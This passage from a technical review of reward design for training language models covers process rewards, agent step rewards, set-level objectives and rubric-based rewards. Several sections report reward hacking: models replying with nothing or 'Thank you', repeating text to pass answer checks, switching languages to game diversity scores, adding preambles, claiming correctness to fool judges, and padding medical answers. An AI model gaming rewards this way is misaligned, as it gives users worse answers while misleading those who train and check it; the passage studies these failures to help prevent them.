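Process rewards alone did about as well as outcome rewards, and runs with process rewards reached the same accuracy on one benchmark in around 30% of the training steps. Combining the two rewards worked best for all three models, even though it used correct answers for only about 800 of the 8,000 training problems.

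The largest gain, for the 7B maths model, came mostly from AMC23, a small benchmark on which the combination scored 82.5 and the other two methods both scored 60. On the remaining four benchmarks, the combination averaged about 46.0, compared with 45.3 for outcome rewards and 45.4 for process rewards.

### How models shrank their answers

Scoring a response by its lowest-rated line delayed reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores without doing the task, but did not prevent it. With process rewards alone, the 7B maths model's scores from the reward model kept rising after training step 270 while its accuracy fell sharply. It had learned to reply with irrelevant phrases such as "Thank you" or with nothing. The reward model reads from left to right, so its rating of a line can't depend on whether anything follows. A response with only one harmless line therefore scores well,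 because that line's good rating is also the minimum.

Another version of the method led models to write a single very long step. The baseline was an average per step, subtracted once for every step, so of two answers with the same total reward, the one with more steps lost more. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by calculating the baseline over tokens. Summing rewards explains why models planned without solving, but the two ways of shrinking an answer came from the baseline and from how the reward model processes text.

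Outcome rewards for a tenth of the problems were enough to stop the empty replies, because an empty reply never contains the right answer. But a model can exploit outcome rewards in other ways. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards in a combined run, training collapsed at step 365. Long, repetitive answers had started to pass the answer check four steps earlier, and the model quickly learned to repeat itself. Giving such answers a score of 0 did not help much, since the model then produced kinds of repetition that the detector missed.

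### Agents that use tools

An agent that searches a website or queries a database takes many steps before it gets a result, and a person would have to judge each kind of step differently. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, avoid labelling steps by learning their scores from whole runs. Their method, iStar, trains a second language model to make successful runs more likely, and failed runs less likely, than the agent's previous version would. An action's score is

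β·log(probability under the second model ÷ probability under the agent's previous version),

where β is a scaling constant. If β is 1, an action whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.4 scores 0.69, and one whose probability falls from 0.5 to 0.25 scores −0.69. The probability of a run's actions is the product of their separate probabilities, so the logarithms add up to a score for the run. Training on comparisons between runs therefore produces a score for each step. Liu and colleagues standardise these scores and add them to an outcome-based score for the run.

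Adding iStar to a training algorithm raised the agent's success rate from 77.4% to 86.5% on WebShop, where the agent has to find and buy a product that matches an instruction, and from 86.3% to 91.7% on a box-pushing puzzle. Each figure is an average of three runs. iStar needs no additional runs, but it does need a second model. It learns which actions correlate with success, which is weaker evidence than changing an action and seeing what happens. An action that successful agents often take could get a high score without helping them succeed.

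Li, Ren and Yan (2026), in *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards*, use a large language model as a coach to rate each action from 0 to 10. The coach sees error messages as well as the agents' inputs and actions, so it can give a low score to the agent that failed to save a file instead of the one that couldn't open it. After training, a team of three 4-billion-parameter models solved 66.7% of a set of AIME competition problems, up from 49.2%. A team of 1.5-billion-parameter models improved from 24.2% to 29.2%. Both results are from the best checkpoint, tested on only 30 problems. They compare each team with itself before training, so they don't show that rating every action works better than rewarding only the final answer.

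On data-science tasks in the same study, the coach gave ratings 0.5 to 1.8 points higher when agents had to predict a quantity than when they had to sort items into classes. Success on the sorting tasks rose from 43.8% to 56.2% and then fell back to 43.8%, while success on the prediction tasks stayed at its peak of 87.5%. Li and colleagues suspect that the agents had learned to exploit the coach's preference, although the test had only six tasks.

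A designer can also write rules for scoring steps. In *Every Step Counts*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions by querying a database. Their method, FineStep, scores a query 0 if it fails or repeats an earlier one. Any other query scores 1 plus the fraction of the correct answer's cells that appear in its result. For example, a query that returns six of the correct answer's ten cells scores 1.6.

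An agent could exploit this rule by returning an entire table, which may contain every cell of the answer. Dai and colleagues allow extra cells on purpose, because a good search often starts broad and then narrows. They limit what an agent can gain this way by setting each step's value to the average of its own score and the next step's value, so no step's value can exceed 2, however many queries the agent makes. The outcome reward still depends on the final result being exactly right.

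### The case for scoring only the outcome

Many designers use no step scores. Cheng and colleagues note that the team behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts and reported a danger that models will exploit scores produced by a neural network. Setlur and colleagues report that earlier automatically trained process rewards had improved on outcome rewards by only 1 or 2 percentage points.

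Outcome rewards are noisy, but the noise averages out. Suppose one way of starting a solution succeeds 60% of the time and another 40%. A single answer reveals little about which is better, but over hundreds of answers the first start will clearly earn more. If a process reward model consistently overrates the second start, a larger sample won't correct the error. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that simple methods do well for a related reason, that the critics they replaced were so inaccurate that little was lost without them.

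This argument holds only if some of the answers are correct. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight answers contains a correct one less than 1% of the time. In all the other groups every answer scores 0, and the model learns nothing from group-relative training. The model's own progress scores are also close to zero, so a useful score has to come from another source, such as a stronger prover, a coach or a rule.

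Comparisons between the two approaches rarely hold total computation fixed. Dai and colleagues come fairly close, because they gave every method the same batch size, number of passes through the data and number of answers per question, and FineStep's rules need no second model. On average across several database benchmarks, FineStep beat group-relative training with outcome rewards by 3.25 points for a 4-billion-parameter model, 2.00 for an 8-billion-parameter model and 1.60 for a 30-billion-parameter model. The lead was smaller against the best of the other methods they tested, at 1.3 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.9 for the 8-billion-parameter model.

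## Scoring one output by what it adds to a set

Some qualities that designers want from a language model can only be judged across many outputs. A researcher who uses a model to simulate survey respondents wants 30% of its answers to be "yes" if 30% of the population would say yes, but a single "yes" is neither right nor wrong. Similarly, a designer may want a set of stories to be diverse, or a set of hypotheses to cover all the plausible explanations of an experiment. In these cases G rates the set, but training still needs a score for each output.

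### Why a shared reward disappears

Group-relative training already samples several outputs for each prompt, so a designer could score the whole group and give every member that score. Suppose a model should simulate a fair coin, and five flips come out as four heads and one tail. The share of heads is 0.8 instead of 0.5, so each flip gets a score of −0.3. Group-relative training then subtracts the group's mean score, which is also −0.3, so every flip ends up with 0. Any score shared by the whole group cancels in this way, so the model learns nothing from it, however far the group was from the target.

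In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried this reward for ten steps, and every update was zero. They then split 256 outputs into four subgroups of 64 and compared each subgroup's score with the average of the four. This gives the model a signal, but it rewards samples of 64 that look like the target, which isn't quite the same as rewarding the model for having the right probabilities.

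Suppose a coin should land heads 0.5% of the time. In 64 flips, the share of heads from a model with exactly the right probabilities misses the target by 0.0073 on average, because the model sometimes produces one or more heads. A model that never produces heads always misses by 0.005, so it gets the better score. In the experiments, the median error on most of the training targets stayed at 0.55 under the subgroup reward.

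### The witness advantage

Arabi and colleagues' own method gives each output i the score

Aᵢ = 2·[q(xᵢ) − fᵢ],

where xᵢ is the outcome that the output states, q(xᵢ) is the target probability of that outcome, and fᵢ is its frequency among the other outputs in the group. They call this score the witness advantage, after a function that statisticians use to show where two distributions differ. For the five flips, the scores are as follows:

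| Output | Target | Frequency among the other four | Score | After subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each head | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| The tail | 0.5 | 0 | +1 | +1.2 |

Training now makes tails more likely and heads less likely.

The frequency has to leave out the output being scored, because including it makes that output's outcome look too common. Suppose the target is 10% heads and the model already produces heads 10% of the time. In a group of five, the other four flips are heads 10% of the time on average, so heads and tails both have an average score of 0, and training leaves the model at 10%. If the frequency included the flip being scored, it would average (1 + 0.4)/5 = 0.28 for a head, giving a score of −0.36, and (1 + 3.6)/5 = 0.92 for a tail, giving a score of −0.04. Training would then make heads rarer even though the model already matched the target.

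Subtracting the group's mean brings back a weaker form of this bias, because each output affects the others' scores and therefore the mean. Arabi and colleagues proved that, for groups of 64, the bias moves the best attainable distribution by at most 0.016 in total variation distance, which for a coin is the difference between two probabilities of heads. By their formula, a model with a target of 10% heads would settle at about 9.4%, or 8.7% if each output counted itself.

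The researchers trained Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small language model that could describe most common distributions correctly but could not sample from them. When a prompt asked for a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, the model gave heads a probability of 0.678. After training, it gave 0.041, which is much closer but still about eight times too high.

They also tested the model on 100 targets from five families of distribution not seen in training. The error in the table is the median distance from the target, minus the distance a perfect sampler would have with the same number of draws. MMLU tests general knowledge, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

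| Method | Error | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Best sampling temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Supervised training on the target probabilities | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Witness advantage | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

The witness advantage removed 36% of the error on these families. For most of the families used in training, it removed 67% of the error when the parameters were new. Supervised training had a lower error on those targets (0.094 against 0.161), but it damaged the model's other abilities.

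Results were better on tasks with at most six possible answers. After training on survey questions and on draws of coloured balls from an urn, the model's error on new questions of both kinds fell by 80–92%, but its MMLU score dropped by 2.1 points. The method needs a finite list of outcomes, so it does not yet apply to free text, where two answers rarely match exactly.

### The slope rule

The witness advantage is one case of a more general rule. Suppose G is a smooth function of the probabilities p(x) with which a model produces each outcome x. A small change to the model then changes G by approximately

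Σ [slope of G with respect to p(x)]·[change in p(x)].

If every outcome instead has a fixed reward r(x), the same change to the model alters the expected reward by

Σ r(x)·[change in p(x)].

The two sums are equal if the designer sets r(x) to the slope of G at the model's current probabilities. Ordinary reinforcement learning then pushes the model in the direction that raises G fastest.

To match a target q, a designer can use G = −Σ [p(x) − q(x)]². Its slope is 2·[q(x) − p(x)], which the witness advantage estimates from the group. Arabi and colleagues proved that the average update with this score, before subtracting the mean, exactly follows the slope of G. A designer who wants variety without a target could use entropy, −Σ p(x)·log p(x), as G. Its slope is −log p(x) − 1, so rarer outcomes get higher scores.

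The designer has to recalculate the slopes as the model changes. If a model should simulate a fair coin but produces 80% heads, the slopes are −0.6 for heads and +0.6 for tails. If the designer kept these slopes as fixed scores, the model would do best by always producing tails, which would lower G from −0.18 to −0.5. Recalculated slopes shrink as the model improves and reach 0 when it produces heads half the time. Fixed scores can never make a mixture the only best policy, because expected reward is a weighted average of the scores, so always producing a top-scoring outcome does at least as well as any mixture.

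In a large set, the slope is closely related to a contribution score. Adding one output to a set of N changes G by approximately

(slope for its outcome − average slope over the set) ÷ (N + 1).

If a set of 100 flips has 80 heads, the average slope is −0.36, so the formula predicts that another tail will raise G by (0.6 + 0.36)/101 = 0.0095. The actual increase is 0.0094. Group-relative training subtracts the average anyway, so scoring each output by its slope has almost the same effect as scoring it by its contribution times a constant.

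The rule is less useful if G has sharp corners. When G is minus the total variation distance, its slope depends only on whether an outcome is too common or too rare, not on the size of the gap. Arabi and colleagues tested a reward that keeps only the sign of the witness advantage. It worked as well as the full version on most families, but on distributions with many rare outcomes its median error ended at 0.60, compared with 0.10 for the full version. In a group of 64, an outcome with a target of 0.1% gets a positive sign whenever none of the other 63 outputs has it, so training pushes its probability up to about 1.1%.

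### The best answer out of several

Sometimes a set only has to contain one good answer. For example, a programmer can ask for four programs, run the tests on all of them, and keep the best. G is then the highest score in the set. If the four programs score 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, removing the best one lowers G from 0.9 to 0.8, and removing any other leaves G unchanged. The contributions are therefore 0.1, 0, 0 and 0. The second program is nearly as good as the first but gets the same credit as the worst. If two programs had scored 0.9, they would have been perfect substitutes, and all four contributions would have been 0.

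This objective is submodular, which means it has diminishing returns. A program never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set within it, so a designer can get a fuller signal by measuring contributions in smaller sets.

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) does this by sampling more answers than the k that count towards G. The method takes every set of k answers, adds up what each answer contributes to the sets it belongs to, and divides that sum by the total number of sets. With four programs and k = 2, there are six pairs. The program that scored 0.8 adds 0 when paired with the best one, 0.5 with the third and 0.7 with the fourth, so its credit is 1.2/6 = 0.2.

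| Program's score | Credit for the best of four | Credit for the best of two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Sorting the scores gives all these credits quickly, without listing the sets. The credits are never negative, and *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) points out that their baseline is therefore too low. The updates are still correct on average, but noisier than they need to be. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) derives a related estimator as a transformation of the rewards and extends it to answers the current model did not produce.

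Walder and Karkhanis trained two models for different values of k and measured the percentage of MATH benchmark problems the models solved. Their comparison includes an earlier method that measures contributions only in the full group.

| Training | Gemma 2 9B, one attempt | Gemma 2 9B, 16 attempts | Llama 3.1 8B, one attempt | Llama 3.1 8B, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 22.2 | 42.6 | 51.2 | 56.8 |
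| k = 8 | 20.7 | 48.4 | 48.6 | 61.9 |
| Full group only | 19.5 | 44.8 | 48.2 | 58.6 |

Training for the best of eight raised the solve rate by 5 to 6 points with 16 attempts, but lowered it by 1.5 to 2.5 points with one. It also did better than the full-group method on both measures, which supports averaging over smaller sets. Walder and Karkhanis suggest starting with a high k and lowering it during training, so that the model explores first and improves its single best answer later.

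### Pass@k when answers are right or wrong

If each answer is simply right or wrong, the best-of-k objective is called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Its slope with respect to p is k·(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹, or k times the chance that the other k − 1 attempts all fail. With k = 4, the slope is 2.92 for a problem the model solves 10% of the time, 0.5 at 50%, and 0.004 at 90%. Training for pass@k therefore concentrates on hard problems.

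It does not directly reward answers for being different. On any one problem, pass@k is highest when p is 1, even if all the answers are identical. Any gain in variety has to come indirectly, for example because the model is under less pressure to repeat an approach that already works fairly often.

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, developed three ways to turn pass@k into scores for individual answers:

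- Split the sampled answers into separate groups of k. A group succeeds if any of its answers is right, and every member gets the group's score.
- Draw many random groups from the same answers, and add up each answer's scores from the groups it appears in.
- Calculate the average over all possible groups with a formula.

With separate groups, a wrong answer gets credit if it happens to share a group with a right one. Averaging over many groups removes most of this luck. Drawing random groups from 32 answers led to about the same pass@k as splitting 128 answers into separate groups. The formula was even steadier than drawing random groups.

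Suppose a model gives eight answers to a problem and k is 4. The formula and ordinary group-relative training, which both divide by the spread, give the following scores.

| Right answers out of 8 | Ordinary training: right, wrong | Pass@4 training: right, wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65, −0.38 | +1.00, −0.14 |
| 2 | +1.73, −0.58 | +0.52, −0.17 |
| 4 | +1.00, −1.00 | +0.12, −0.12 |
| 5 | +0.77, −1.29 | 0, 0 |

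When right answers are rare, a wrong answer is penalized only slightly, so the model can try something unusual with little risk. Once five answers are right, every group of four contains at least one right answer, and the problem no longer affects training.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on a set of puzzles. Its accuracy with one attempt was 4.7% before training, 12.9% after ordinary training and 17.9% after pass@k training. Pass@k training followed by ordinary training raised it to 30.8%. Some of that last gain may come from the extra training, and much of it came from one category of puzzle, where accuracy rose from 14.0% to 96.9%. The benefit was much smaller for a 32-billion-parameter model, which reached 45.2% with ordinary training and 46.8% with pass@k training followed by ordinary training.

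The researchers also checked whether the model improved simply because some wrong answers received positive rewards. They gave positive rewards to a random 10%, 30% or 50% of wrong answers, and the results got worse as the proportion rose.

### Multiplying quality by diversity

When a user wants several good stories or hypotheses, a set with one excellent answer is not enough. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, introduced DARLING, which gives each answer the score

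quality × (share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning).

A trained classifier decides whether two answers mean the same thing. For example, two of four jokes about programming might use the same pun. Each of those two differs from two of the other three jokes, so its diversity is 2/3. The other two jokes each have a diversity of 1. If every joke has a quality of 0.9, the scores are 0.6, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9.

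If G instead counted the value of each distinct joke once, each of the two punning jokes would have a difference reward of 0, because the other would substitute for it. DARLING discounts duplicates only partly, so its scores don't exactly equal each output's contribution to that G.

Li and colleagues compared DARLING with ordinary group-relative training on Llama 3.1 8B. They used AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's, and NoveltyBench, which counts how many of a model's answers are distinct.

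| Training | AlpacaEval | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| Group-relative | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| Group-relative, without dividing by the spread | 52.6% | 2.28 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |

DARLING doesn't divide by the spread either, so more than half of its lead over ordinary training on AlpacaEval comes from a change unrelated to diversity. But the increase in distinct answers comes mainly from the diversity term. On competition maths, DARLING raised the success rate of two other models by 1.9 and 3.5 points with one attempt, and by 10.2 and 7.6 points with 128 attempts.

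Li and colleagues multiplied the two terms partly because they have different scales, so adding them requires adjusting their weights. After the researchers put both terms on the same scale, adding them worked nearly as well, with 53.2% on AlpacaEval and 5.23 distinct answers.

A product can still favour a bad answer. Suppose three of four answers correctly state Albert Einstein's birthday and have a quality of 0.9, while the fourth is vague and has a quality of 0.4. The correct answers each score 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3, and the vague one scores 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. This cannot happen if wrong answers have a quality of 0, as in DARLING's maths experiments.

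### Diversity above a quality threshold

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces MoDA, which gives an answer credit for diversity only if its quality reaches a threshold. To set the threshold for each prompt, the original model writes five answers. The threshold is their lowest quality score plus a fraction of the gap between their mean and highest scores. If the scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and the fraction is one half, the threshold is 2 + 0.5 × (8 − 5) = 3.5. An answer that scores 3 then gets no credit for diversity. An answer that scores 4 can get credit even though it is worse than the original model's average of 5, so the threshold does not prevent every loss of quality.

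MoDA measures an answer's diversity by its distance from the most similar other answer in the group. Two identical answers both get 0, and one unusual answer cannot raise the diversity scores of the others. The reward also has a separate quality term, which levels off well above the threshold.

During training, the model writes a group of answers, each under a different role instruction such as "You are role 3". Users can include the roles when they want several ideas and leave them out when a question has one answer, such as Einstein's birthday. Asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 before training.

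In tests with reasoning mode off, the original Qwen3 8B averaged 62.9% on seven general benchmarks, two versions trained with DARLING averaged 57.9% and 62.7%, and MoDA averaged 73.2%. MoDA also produced more diverse answers on average. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the threshold, since the methods also differ in their roles, penalties and quality models.

Variants of MoDA provide more direct evidence. The variant with only the diversity reward gave the most diverse answers, but its accuracy collapsed when it used its roles. A variant that used a weighted sum of quality and diversity, with no threshold, produced modest diversity at a low weight and hurt general performance at higher weights. MoDA itself had mixed results when reasoning was on. Its general benchmark average rose only from 75.8% to 76.8%, and its quality score on NoveltyBench fell from 4.90 to 3.39 while diversity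 rose sharply.

### How models game diversity scores

A diversity score rewards any difference it can detect, including unwanted ones. Li and colleagues tested a version of DARLING that measured diversity by the share of four-word sequences in an answer that appeared in none of the other answers. On maths problems, the model learned to switch to another language or comment on how hard the problem was. Both produce unusual word sequences without a new way of solving the problem. Its average success rate with one attempt was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for ordinary training and 26.9% for the version that compared meanings.

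Comparing meanings makes these tricks less rewarding, since a translated solution is still the same solution, but a model can still exploit a diversity score. MoDA measures distance in meaning and has a quality threshold, yet it also needs explicit penalties for excessive length, answering in the wrong language and mentioning the role. In some cases, removing the language penalty led the model to mix languages, and quality fell.

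Models can also game the quality score, so a threshold is only as reliable as the model that measures quality. MoDA's quality model favoured long answers, and one model trained with it, GLM-4 9B, began adding needless preambles such as "As a model…". Removing the preambles raised its quality score on NoveltyBench from 2.74 to 3.30.

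## Splitting one judgement of quality into separate criteria

A computer can check a program by running its tests, but it has no similar way to check whether a medical answer is good. Designers often split that judgement into a list of criteria, called a rubric, and have a language model check the answer against each one. G is then the quality of the whole answer, and the criteria are the parts.

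### How a rubric becomes a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, developed what has become the standard procedure:

1. A strong language model reads a question and a reference answer, and writes 7 to 20 criteria for that question.
2. It labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, which is a common mistake to avoid.
3. The designer gives each label a weight. Gunjal and colleagues used 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls.
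4. The model in training writes several answers to the question.
5. A second model, the judge, decides whether each answer meets each criterion. Avoiding a pitfall counts as meeting it.
6. The reward is the total weight of the criteria the answer meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

Suppose a rubric has one essential criterion (weight 1.0), one important criterion (0.7) and one optional criterion (0.3). An answer that meets only the essential and optional criteria gets a reward of (1.0 + 0.3) ÷ (1.0 + 0.7 + 0.3) = 0.65. Group-relative training then compares this reward with those of the other answers to the same question.

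In a second version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one rating from 1 to 10. Nobody has to choose numerical weights, because the judge decides how much each criterion matters. Gunjal and colleagues call the weighted sum explicit aggregation and the overall rating implicit aggregation.

### Weighted sum or overall rating

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with both versions, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The overall rating gave the best results. Compared with a judge that rated answers without criteria, it raised scores in relative terms by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

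Part of the improvement came from the reference answers. On 1,000 HealthBench conversations, a model trained on ratings without criteria scored 23.9%. Showing the judge a reference answer raised the score to 31.7%, and a rubric based on that answer raised it to 35.9%. GPT-4o-mini also graded the main HealthBench comparison, so that test could miss answers that exploited GPT-4o-mini's mistakes.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) repeats the comparison with a different judge for the final evaluation. The researchers trained Qwen3 4B on medical questions, with three runs for each method, and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on separate physician-written criteria that the training never used, such as whether the answer clearly tells someone to seek emergency care.

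| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Overall rating | 34.9 | 36.7 |

The overall rating did better on both measures, although its appropriateness was still far below the untrained model's. It also did better than the sum in dialogue, but in science it recovered little of what the sum had lost.

An overall rating can reflect problems that no criterion covers. In one emergency, a model trained on the weighted sum advised calling 911, but only after 2,165 characters of other text. The answer meets a criterion that only requires mentioning 911, but a judge rating the whole answer can mark it down for giving the advice so late.

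Developers still use weighted sums, and some report large gains. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical model trained partly with a weighted sum. It scored 51.5 on a difficult subset of HealthBench, compared with 23.8 for its base model. The researchers did not adjust these scores for length, though, and longer answers tend to meet more criteria.

### Nine good points and one dangerous error

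Suppose a rubric for a question about medicine has ten equally weighted criteria. One is that the dose is right, and the other nine concern style. A polished answer with a dangerous dose meets all nine style criteria and scores 0.9. A plain answer with the right dose that meets three of the style criteria scores 0.4.

One rubric in Gunjal and colleagues' own dataset has this weakness. It is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. A formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidosis too quickly can cause harm. Under the dataset's numerical weights, applying the formula earns 5 points, using the patient's data earns 3, and recommending the safe dose earns 5. An answer that applies the formula to the patient's data and recommends all 780 units therefore gets 8 points,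 while one that just gives the safe dose gets 5. The rubric's only penalty is 1 point, which is too small to reverse that order.

Giving the dose a larger weight can fix the ranking. In the example with ten criteria, the plain correct answer wins if the dose has more than six times the weight of a style point. If it has more than nine times the weight, every answer with the right dose beats every answer with the wrong one. But the designer has to raise that weight whenever the list of criteria gets longer.

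A criterion's actual influence may also differ from its assigned weight. Some judges give a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a criterion's influence then depends on the gap between the judge's scores for answers that meet it and answers that don't. If that gap is 20 for "uses headings" and 5 for "gives the right dose", headings count four times as much at equal weights. Equalising the gaps did not help, partly because it magnified the noise in criteria with small gaps. In one test, it reduced the share of groups in which every answer was in the right order from 75.3% to 70.3%.

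### Vetoes, minima, products and conditions

Other ways of combining the criteria prevent style from making up for a wrong dose:

- A veto sets the reward to 0 if a vital criterion fails, and otherwise leaves the sum as it is.
- A minimum gives the answer the score of its worst criterion.
- A product multiplies the scores of all the criteria.
- A conditional criterion counts only if another one holds. For example, "explains clearly how to take the medicine" might count only if the dose is right.

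In the conditional column below, six of the nine style points count only if the dose is right, because they concern how the answer presents the dose. The plain answers meet two of those six and one of the other three.

| Answer | Sum | Veto | Minimum or product | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished, right dose | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Plain, right dose | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Polished, wrong dose | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
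| Plain, wrong dose | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

Vetoes are common in tests of professional work. In *KWBench* (2026), an answer that fails any mandatory criterion scores 0, while one that passes them all scores 0.40, plus up to 0.60 for the other criteria. Similarly, *Bank-World* (2026) multiplies the weighted average by 1 if every mandatory requirement holds and by 0 otherwise.

The drawback of a veto is that the model learns nothing from comparing two answers that both fail it. If the model gets the dose right 10% of the time, 43% of groups of eight answers contain no correct dose, so every answer in those groups scores 0. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a slightly more lenient rule with graded scores. An answer keeps its reward if it only partly satisfies one essential criterion, but its reward drops to 0 if it fails one or only partly satisfies two.

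Taking the minimum of the criterion scores gives the same result as multiplying them when every verdict is yes or no, but the two differ for graded scores. If all ten criteria score 0.9, the minimum is 0.9 and the product is about 0.35. A minimum suits cases where one failure spoils the whole, as with the lines of a proof, but improving any criterion except the worst doesn't raise the overall score.

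A product gives a weak model little guidance. Suppose the model has an independent 50% chance of meeting each of the ten criteria. Raising its chance on one criterion by 0.1 raises the expected sum by 0.01 but the expected product by only 0.0002. If the chance on each of the other nine is 95%, the same improvement raises the expected product by 0.063, so a product mainly rewards finishing an answer that is already nearly right. A product also increases the effect of the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly rejects 5% of the criteria that an answer meets, a perfect answer averages 0.95 under a sum but gets full marks under a product only 60% of the time.

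Unlike a veto, a conditional criterion still distinguishes the two answers in the table that give the wrong dose, so it keeps more of the signal. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) extends the idea to a graph of dependencies among all the criteria. Someone must identify these dependencies for every question, much as a designer using generalised additive independence must know which parts interact. A few conditions may still not be enough, because the polished answer with the wrong dose scores 0.3, while an answer that gives only the right dose scores 0.1.

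*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* introduces ProRubric, a compromise in which a language model sorts the criteria into two to five clusters, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where the patient should go. A cluster counts only if the answer meets all its criteria, and the reward is a weighted sum over clusters. Sorting the original criteria this way, without rewording them, raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.9. The full method, which also rewrites each cluster as a short description that includes a condition for failing it, reached 36.8.

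The researchers also tried a single cluster, which makes the whole rubric all-or-nothing. In about two thirds of the groups of answers, every answer then received the same reward. Appropriateness was no worse, at 36.9, but coverage fell from 35.0 to 33.5. Grading each cluster from 0 to 3 worked about as well as a yes or no, so the benefit doesn't seem to come from strictness. None of these versions rewards each criterion separately.

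### How models satisfy the list with worse answers

Under a weighted sum, a model can raise its reward by meeting the easiest criteria. ProRubric showed this by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower the reward, because no criterion penalised it. After training, the model answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

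Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern with a 7-billion-parameter model. Three leading language models compared its medical answers before and after training. They chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubrics, but chose the original's on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for accuracy and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

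Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics were part of the cause. About 90% of the weight was for including something, and only 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. A rubric's writer can easily list what a good answer should contain but cannot list every way an answer might mislead.

The judge's errors made things worse. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a better judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion.

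One study emphasises missing criteria as the cause, and the other emphasises adding the criteria up. The ProRubric experiment shows that adding them up matters, because the researchers changed only how the criteria were combined, and this recovered some of the lost appropriateness. It recovered only about a third, and missing criteria could explain some of the rest. The effect also depends on the subject, since in writing, appropriateness rose by 16 points under the weighted sum. Both studies rely mainly on language models to judge quality, and Mahmoud and colleagues trained each version only once.

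*ConRub-Med* (2026) subtracts credit for incorrect content, so an answer doesn't always gain by mentioning more things. It averaged 51.5 on medical tests, compared with 49.3 when criteria were scored only as met or not met, even though its training rewards were lower. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) found that some aspects of quality got worse while the total rubric score rose. Its method therefore compares answers on each aspect separately, so that the aspects with the most criteria don't dominate.

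A model can also exploit the judge by claiming that its answer is correct. *OPD Before RL* (2026) deals with this by grading answers again with a judge that must quote supporting text and ignore such claims. Late in training, all eight answers got full marks under the original scoring in 41.2% of groups, so the rubric no longer separated them.

### What splitting does for the judge

Separate verdicts are easier to check. If an answer fails a criterion about drug dose, a doctor can check the dose to see whether the judge was right, whereas a rating of 6 out of 10 doesn't show what went wrong. According to *Prosa* (2026), a single overall score is also harder to reproduce and requires a stronger judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives another reason to judge criteria one at a time, which is that doing so may reduce the halo effect, the tendency for a good impression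 of one quality, such as polished writing, to raise the ratings of others.

A rubric can make a cheaper judge good enough to use in training. In experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, giving the judge a rubric raised the trained model's score from 22.0% to 26.7% with a 7-billion-parameter judge, and from 25.3% to 27.9% with GPT-4o-mini. These judges gave overall ratings, so the results support writing the criteria down but don't show that a judge should score each criterion separately and add up the verdicts. Separate verdicts can also cost more. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) points out that the number of requests to the judge grows with the number of criteria, and presents a method that selects which criteria to check.

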